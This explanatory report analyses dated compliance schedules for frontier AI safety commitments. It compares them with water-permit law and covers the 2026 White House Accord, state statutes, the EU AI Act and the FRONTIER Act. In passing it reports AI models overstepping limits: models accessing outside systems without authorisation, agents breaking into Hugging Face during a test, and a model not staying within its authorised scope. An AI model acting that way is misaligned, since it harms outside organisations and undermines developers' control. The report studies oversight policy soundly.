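# Enforceable staged compliance schedules for frontier AI safety commitments

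## What a staged compliance schedule is and what makes it enforceable

A staged compliance schedule breaks a duty into steps, gives each step a date or a triggering event, and sets a consequence for missing it. Regulators use one when the result they want takes time to achieve. A factory may need two years to build a treatment plant that stops it polluting a river, and a regulator who checks only at the end of those two years will learn of a failure too late to do much about it. The steps, or milestones, let the regulator check progress earlier. US water law has used such schedules for decades. It is a newer question whether they could hold AI companies to their safety commitments.

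### What frontier developers have promised

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a frontier model as one capable enough that it could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They conceded that this definition was too loose for a statute, and each law since then has set its own threshold. Although the contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the paper concluded that self-regulation would probably not protect the public without government intervention.

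Self-regulation here mostly means safety frameworks, which are developers' own published policies on testing their models for severe risks and responding to the results. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and identifies nine recurring elements.

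| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To keep outsiders from getting hold of the model's trained parameters | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
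| Halting deployment | To hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building the model in the same case | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | To test at stated points, such as before release or during training | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
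| Updates | To revise the framework from time to time | 12 |

These are substantial promises, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. Much of the timing depends on a model's stage of development (such as during training or before release) or on whether it has crossed a threshold, which the company itself judges. All twelve companies also expect to rewrite their frameworks, and Anthropic did so in February 2026, after METR's comparison. A fixed date gives outsiders something to check, such as whether a developer that promised to have an external auditor under contract by 31 March has that contract on 1 April.

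### Six questions to ask of any schedule

A date is only one part of what makes a schedule enforceable. Six questions cover the rest:

1. Whom does it bind? A duty on "industry" binds nobody in particular.
2. What must they do? The step has to be concrete enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it happened.
3. By what date, or on what trigger?
4. Who checks? It may be the company, a regulator or an outside auditor, and whoever it is needs access to the evidence.
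5. What follows a miss?
6. Who may change the terms, and does anyone else get to see them do it?

A deadline is weak if the two parties can move it by exchanging letters, even if the fine for missing it is large.

### The water permit as a model

A factory or sewage works in the United States needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit may contain a schedule of compliance. The Clean Water Act defines this schedule as including "an enforceable sequence of actions or operations" leading to compliance with a limit or standard (GovInfo, 2013). The Act binds any "person", which it defines to include corporations, cities and states.

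Under section 122.47 of Title 40 of the federal regulations, a schedule must bring the permit holder into compliance as soon as possible, and no later than any deadline in the Act. If the schedule runs for more than a year, it must contain interim requirements, such as letting a contract, starting construction and finishing construction, with dates no more than one year apart (six months for sewage sludge). If work takes more than a year and can't sensibly be divided into stages, the permit must set dates for progress reports instead. Within 14 days of each interim and final date, the permit holder must tell the Director, the official in charge of the permit, in writing whether it has complied.

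Suppose an electroplating firm's permit requires it to sign a construction contract by month 6, break ground by month 12, finish building by month 24 and meet its discharge limit by month 27. The federal rule allows all of these gaps between deadlines. Illinois, which issues permits under the federal Act, would not allow the twelve months between breaking ground and finishing, because the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Schedules of Compliance* sets a maximum of nine.

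If month 6 passes and the firm has no contract, it has broken the law, even though the river is no dirtier than the day before and the final limit does not apply for another 21 months. The Act defines "effluent limitation", its term for a legal limit on discharges, to include schedules of compliance. The schedule is also a condition of the permit, and under the regulations any noncompliance with a permit violates the Act. The Illinois rule is the most explicit, requiring interim dates to be enforceable without proof that the firm exceeded a discharge limit or harmed the water. The Act's enforcement section, as published on the website of the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, specifically mentions violations of an interim compliance schedule, and an order about one may give the violator at most 30 days to comply.

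The regulator therefore doesn't have to argue about harm. It can prove its case with the permit, a calendar and the firm's own 14-day notice, if the firm filed one. Knowingly making a false statement in that notice can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison, and inspectors may enter the premises and copy the records.

Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 per day for each violation, and the eCFR lists the inflation-adjusted figure as $68,445. If the electroplating firm signs its contract 60 days late, that delay alone could bring a penalty of up to about $4.1 million, though the actual penalty may be far lower. The firm could also lose its permit. The regulations expressly bar it from arguing in its defence that it could have complied only by cutting production or shutting down.

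The permit holder may ask for more time, but asking does not suspend the date. The Director may modify a schedule for good cause, and the regulation's examples are events largely outside the permit holder's control, such as a flood, a strike or a shortage of materials. Such a change requires a draft permit and public notice. With the permit holder's consent, the Director may also move an interim date by up to 120 days without public notice, provided that the move does not interfere with meeting the final date. Neither route can extend a schedule past a deadline in the Act.

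The regulation also allows a company to stop its discharge instead of complying. If the company is undecided, its permit can contain two schedules, one leading to compliance and the other to an end of the discharge. Both set the same early date by which the company must choose, and it must show its choice through a firm public commitment, such as a board resolution.

### Dates and capability triggers

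The electroplating firm's milestones were all dates. Building a treatment plant follows a known order, so the permit writer can estimate how long each step should take. Frontier developers have more often tied their promises to capability triggers, which impose a duty once a model can do a specified thing. OpenAI's framework, in the passages METR quotes, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" capability must have safeguards before the company deploys it, while one that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In biology and chemistry, "High" means the model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

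A trigger imposes the duty when the danger appears, whereas a fixed date may come a year before anyone needs the safeguard, or a year after. But it is harder to tell whether a trigger has been met than whether a date has passed. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice takes experiments and considerable judgement, and under a voluntary framework the developer decides. A developer that tests late or badly postpones its own duty, perhaps without intending to.

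Regulators can combine event-triggered and dated duties by setting a deadline that runs from the event. For example, a water permit holder must orally report noncompliance that may endanger health or the environment within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An AI schedule could similarly require a safeguard within a set number of days of a test result. It would also need a calendar date for the test itself, or the safeguard deadline might never be triggered.

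### Penalties and withheld benefits

A staged schedule can be enforced by fining a company after it misses a milestone, or by withholding something the company wants until it meets the milestone. Money withheld this way is paid in instalments called tranches. A rule that withholds permission to release a model, train a larger one or buy chips is called an access gate. Water law uses both fines and gates. A new plant must have its pollution controls installed and running before it discharges anything. To keep discharging, a permit holder must apply for a new permit at least every five years, and the authority may refuse if the holder has broken its permit conditions.

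Fines and gates differ in who has to act. To collect a fine, a regulator must notice the violation, decide to pursue it and prove the case. If it does nothing, the company carries on as before. At a gate, the company has to wait for the regulator. A slow or understaffed regulator therefore delays the company, which gives the company strong reasons both to produce its evidence and to complain about the regulator. Terminating an existing permit falls between the two because it takes away a benefit but requires the Director to go through a formal procedure.

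### Binding and enforced

A duty is legally binding if the law attaches a consequence to breaking it, but enforcement depends on whether somebody acts when a breach occurs. Setting dates does not by itself make a duty binding or ensure that it is enforced. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has milestones for 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but it is voluntary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same dates would legally bind the companies if they were in a consent decree, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, and a company that missed one could be held in contempt.

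The water permit is clearly binding, but how often officials enforce its interim dates depends on their budgets and priorities. Under the regulation, a missed date is "grounds for enforcement action", which allows action but does not guarantee it. However, the permit holder must report its own misses, so an agency cannot easily claim that it did not know. The Act's provision for citizen suits, in the text on GovInfo, also covers permit conditions, so a neighbour downstream can take the electroplating firm to court over its missing contract.

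An agency that wants to avoid a fight can ignore a missed deadline or agree beforehand to extend it. An ignored violation stays on the record and a citizen may still sue over it, but after an extension, missing the original date is no longer a violation. Extensions are also harder for outsiders to spot, particularly when they need no public notice, and a schedule that officials have extended three times can show a record of perfect compliance. Anyone who judges a schedule by its fines and violations should therefore count its extensions too.

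## First view: dates agreed with the companies are enough

A government can get a dated safety schedule most quickly by asking the companies for one. The Trump administration has done this and considers the result enough, at least for now. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that President Trump calls the agreement "morally binding" and opposes federal legislation. Some of the executives who signed may see it as a first stage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

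### The case for agreed dates

Dates agreed with the companies can be set quickly. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, settled dates with the administration 65 days later, and face their first deadline on 31 December, 93 days after signing. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse over AI safeguards. Even if it passed a law now, an agency would probably have to write regulations and defend them in court before the first milestone fell due.

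Supporters also argue that the companies know things that officials don't. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into the models because they are so complex. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that developers hold technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that a rulebook prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in a report by the House task force on AI that was less than two years old.

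If the companies and the government find that a test no longer measures the right thing, they can replace it in a week, whereas changing a water permit usually takes a draft and public notice. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this flexibility and each developer's freedom to choose its auditor without the government having to license one. It adds that audits would help courts tell a reckless developer from one that had an honest accident.

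Another argument, which may be the best, is about competition. A developer that holds back a model while it improves its safeguards can lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If all the main rivals accept the same date, none of them falls behind by meeting it. But rivals who coordinate invite antitrust claims. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise such concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute with the same dates would carry less of this risk, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

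### What the six companies agreed

Trump signed the one-page Accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

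Infosecurity Magazine connects the words about hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported test incidents of their own.

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" over time to turn these steps into law, but the Accord has no legal force. It imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review points out, and it originally had no firm deadlines.

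The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, became responsible for adding them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. That window closes in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last milestone announced so far. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards.

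On 3 December the task force met the companies, and the White House announced the dates. The wording CNA quotes varies from one milestone to the next.

| Milestone | Due | Verb | Would two people agree on whether it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | On whether the team exists, but perhaps not on whether it has enough staff or authority |
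| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | On whether there is a contract, but perhaps not on whether the auditor is independent |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | On whether there was an announcement, but not on whether the process covers the right things |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" | Hardly, since the companies set the minimum themselves |
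| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Yes, from the minutes |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all the measures, but in the White House's wording it covers only the board meeting. The weakest verb is a strange choice for a meeting, which is easy to arrange and verify. A company that aims to hold one and fails has arguably kept its word. The difference between "agreed" and "committed" probably matters less, because neither word creates a legal duty here.

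The milestones also stop well short of the result the public wants. Faisal notes that 31 December is the deadline for hiring an auditor, but that there is no deadline for finishing an audit or putting the safeguards fully into practice. The controls are supposed to watch "critical areas" that nobody has yet fully defined. The electroplating firm's schedule also began with a contract, but it ended with a limit on what the firm could put in the river.

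More dates may follow. An official told the news site Semafor that the companies had promised a clear timetable for establishing their controls, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. A company could seemingly meet that requirement with a roadmap it never uses.

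Four of the six questions from the previous section have the same answer for every milestone. The schedule does well on whom it covers. It names six companies, with SpaceX now replacing its subsidiary xAI, but does not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

The Accord does worse on who checks compliance. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company picks the firm that will judge it. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow common standards and answer to a regulator. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI audits.

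A company that misses a date faces embarrassment and perhaps an annoyed White House. That annoyance could matter a good deal to companies that want federal contracts or export licences, but it depends on the mood of the administration, and the company can't know the consequences in advance.

The companies and the task force can agree a new date at any time, and no rule requires them to disclose it. The administration has kept terms private before. In August it told a handful of firms that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). But the December dates are public, so a journalist can call all six companies on 1 January and ask for the auditor's name.

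### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven US companies that were meant to make AI products safe before release (Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

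The study scored public evidence, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But the scores do show that outsiders could not tell whether most of these companies had kept that promise. The 2023 commitments also had no milestones, so they are poor evidence of how companies treat a deadline.

The Seoul commitments are better evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more signed up later. The date seems to have had some effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that February. But METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the twenty companies still had none. xAI published only a draft in time for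 Paris and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date too, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and published the final version in August. No company faced a penalty for missing a deadline.

Publishing a framework was also one of the easier commitments to meet. The Seoul text commits companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds, yet several of the frameworks in METR's comparison contain no commitment to halt development.

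Anthropic's policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company removed the pledge before it fell due. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported at the time in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company made the change openly and its own policy allowed it, so it missed no milestone. Supporters of agreed schedules can reply that Anthropic's reason was competition, which a common date for all six companies is meant to address. However, a common date addresses competition only if the rivals keep to it.

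### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped work in 2026 although no statute required them to. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so this looks like a capability trigger working as written.

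OpenAI went further that month. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after more incidents involving its agents, it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

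These decisions must have been expensive, and they are the best evidence for the first view. OpenAI shelved a flagship model, which suggests that developers sometimes give up revenue without a legal order.

The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will keep to a schedule. OpenAI paused training in August after an attack in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the attack and been ignored, and that executives had called for faster testing. Each company also decided for itself when to pause and when it had done enough to resume, so an outsider who thought two weeks was too short had no milestone to cite.

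### When a broken promise breaks the law

The Cato Institute argues that the Accord is more enforceable than it appears, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks a public promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the agency's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC must show that a company's representation or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive.

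If a signatory had no auditor on 1 January, the FTC would first have to find a statement by the company itself, because the dates come from a White House announcement and not from the Accord that the companies signed. A company that repeated the date on its website, or told customers in February that an independent auditor was monitoring its models, would be much more exposed to FTC action. The FTC would then have to show that customers cared about the statement, which is easier with a bank buying a cybersecurity tool than with a student using a chatbot for homework.

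Missing a date is also not automatically deceptive. If a company honestly meant to hire an auditor, failed, and said so promptly, the FTC would struggle to identify whom it had misled. The FTC would have the same difficulty with a company that rewrites its safety framework in public, as Anthropic did. Deception law is therefore the greatest risk for companies that keep claiming to have done something they haven't. A developer can avoid most of that risk by admitting the delay or by promising less in the first place.

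The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it has applied the same law to claims about AI products. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 to settle FTC charges that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. But the agency's power to get money for a first offence is limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers. The usual result is an order that carries penalties if the company later breaks it. The fifth view covers such orders.

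It is also uncertain whether the FTC would want to enforce the dates. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that agreed them, according to Crowell & Moring, so the agency would be punishing a breach of a schedule he helped oversee. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Yet the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. State attorneys general can bring similar claims under their own consumer laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation.

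Investors can also sue under securities law, and Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia all have listed shares. A shareholder claiming fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule, must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. The shareholder must also have relied on the statement in trading and lost money as a result. A claim over a missed auditor date could easily fail to show a loss, because the share price might not move.

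Vague wording protects the company here too. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, a federal appeals court rejected shareholders' claims because the code expressed aspirations. The phrase "will aim to" would greatly help a company make the same defence. Federal law also protects many forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

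That shelter does not cover initial public offerings, and investors who sue over a false statement in the registration document need not prove intent. This matters for Anthropic, which warns investors in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, Duball reports. If the company had also given a firm date for an auditor there, investors could test that claim against the facts at the time the document took effect. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading claims about their use of AI.

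No court or agency appears to have held a frontier developer liable for breaking a voluntary safety commitment. The current lawsuits rest on other grounds. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, for instance, alleges a violation of California's law on unauthorised computer access, according to Duball. The people suing over "pacing" complain that the companies cooperated too much.

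Contract law is even less help to the public. A claimant must usually show that the company made its promise in exchange for something, and that the claimant was a party to the bargain or someone it was meant to benefit. The signatories received no obvious payment or legal concession for signing the Accord, and a member of the public would have trouble proving a right to enforce it. A business customer is better placed because it can write the auditor's date into its own purchase agreement and refuse to pay if the company misses it.

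## Second view: put the dates in law and fine those who miss them

A statute could set much the same dates as the White House Accord and allow fines for companies that miss them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants binding rules of this kind, as do state legislators from both parties and several members of Congress. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that give frontier developers duties with set dates, but Congress has not.

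### The case for dates in law

A statute binds every company that crosses its threshold, whether or not the company signed anything. The Accord leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, as well as any startup that trains a frontier model next year. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would give a company 90 days to comply once it is large enough to qualify. Equal duties also address the competitive worry that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, because a rival that skipped a required safeguard would be breaking the law.

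Anthropic itself now wants legislation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company has shared with members of Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic has presumably drafted rules that it finds acceptable, but it is at least willing to be bound by them.

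Supporters also want terms that a company can't rewrite. A developer has to persuade the task force to move a date in the Accord, but to move one in a statute it has to persuade a legislature to vote for the change in public. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies should not police themselves, since no other industry does.

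State legislators add that somebody has to act while Congress doesn't. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, made this argument at a panel in December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

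Legislation is slow even when it passes. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than eighteen months later. A government could sensibly use quicker, agreed dates like the Accord's in the meantime, as long as it doesn't treat them as a reason to stop legislating.

### Four laws as schedules

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risks they find.

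| Law | Main duties | Date or trigger | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, report serious incidents | New models since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; available since 2 August 2026 |
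| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Since 1 January 2026; incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar framework and reporting duties | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
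| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit of compliance | Audits every year from 2028 | An independent auditor, as well as the state | On the pattern of the other two states |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers under Article 101 for breaching them until August 2026. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing to let officials evaluate a model, which helps it get evidence. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

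The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk once a company has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. This trigger is easier to check than one based on capability, because a developer has to plan and pay for its computing power and keeps records of it. But computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and later models may be more capable while using less of it.

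Other duties in the Act have no fixed deadline. A developer must report a serious incident "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument about how much delay is acceptable. The EU's voluntary code of practice specifies limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Most of California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, but it can specify "another reasonable schedule" instead, which makes this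 deadline easy to meet.

According to Tam, in *United States*, New York gives developers less time to report an incident, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that does business in all three states therefore faces a staged schedule that no single legislature designed. It has had to publish a framework since January 2026. From January 2027 it must report incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 it must also undergo audits.

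California and New York don't let a member of the public sue over a missed date, as a neighbour can under the Clean Water Act. If the state attorney general does nothing, the violation goes unpunished.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

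The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
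| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Retain an independent verification organisation |

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while an independent verification organisation, which needs a government licence, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The organisation sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months, so the developer can't see it first and ask for a gentler version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also bars a developer from hiring an auditor in which it has a financial interest, or from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

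If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days, until 28 August, to issue rules on the minimum contents of a framework and on licensing verifiers. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks, register and hire an auditor.

The verification duty falls due one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on the work, not on a fixed calendar date. If the first licence came on 1 December 2027, a company such as Google would have until 1 December 2028 to retain a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never fall due. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for the first licence.

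The maximum penalty for breaking the main duties is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier, so in California the same delay might count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The FRONTIER Act sets a much smaller penalty, $10,000 a day, for developing or running a frontier model without registering.

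The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue for these penalties and for an injunction ordering the company to comply. State suits are a useful safeguard if the federal government prefers not to act. But if the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop. Under the bill, it could restart only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution, so a weak federal settlement could probably block a stronger state case.

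It is also unclear who would do the daily work. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. That line gives the official no staff. The bill does authorise registration fees, but only to fund the registration scheme. An official without staff would struggle to finish three sets of regulations in 180 days, let alone inspect a licensed verifier's methods.

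### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision provides for orders that require a developer to make specific corrections, backed by penalties and the courts. In the July version, the verifier's report must list recommended corrections, but these are not yet milestones. An order to fix a specific weakness by a specific date would set a milestone, and a court could tell whether the company had met it.

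The new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people, and submit to audits of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these details from Politico, which also reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

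Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also set civil penalties for violations and create a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

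Neither proposal is law. The FRONTIER Act is a House bill whose revised text Trahan has not released. The SAFE AI Act is only an outline, and its sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will need to introduce both in the next Congress.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Fifty-six is four short of the votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could reach 60 because concern about AI crosses party lines. A presidential veto is the bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need about 11 Republicans in the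 Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin notes that President Trump firmly opposes binding AI regulation. But in March 2026 his White House proposed a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. The sponsors may therefore have to choose between a strong bill that he would veto and a weaker one that he would sign.

### Complying without becoming safer

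Most of the deadlines in the state laws are for producing documents. A developer could publish its framework on time, file every incident report within 72 hours and still release a dangerous model.

Supporters can reply that publication makes the promise enforceable. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. If a developer commits in its framework to hold a model back until certain safeguards work, California's attorney general can sue if it releases the model anyway. With a voluntary framework, a regulator would have to prove deception instead.

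This reply works only as well as the framework, which the developer writes. The penalty gives the developer a reason to promise less, or at least to promise vaguely. Even when such a law fixes the date, the developer can still rewrite much of what is due then. For example, SB 53 would not stop a developer from removing a pledge to pause from its statutory framework, though the developer would have to publish its reasons.

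Under the FRONTIER Act, federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Honest experts could disagree completely about that, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are nearly as hard to measure.

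Even so, the licensing rules give a verifier good reason to report weaknesses in writing, despite the risk of losing a client. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to make it.

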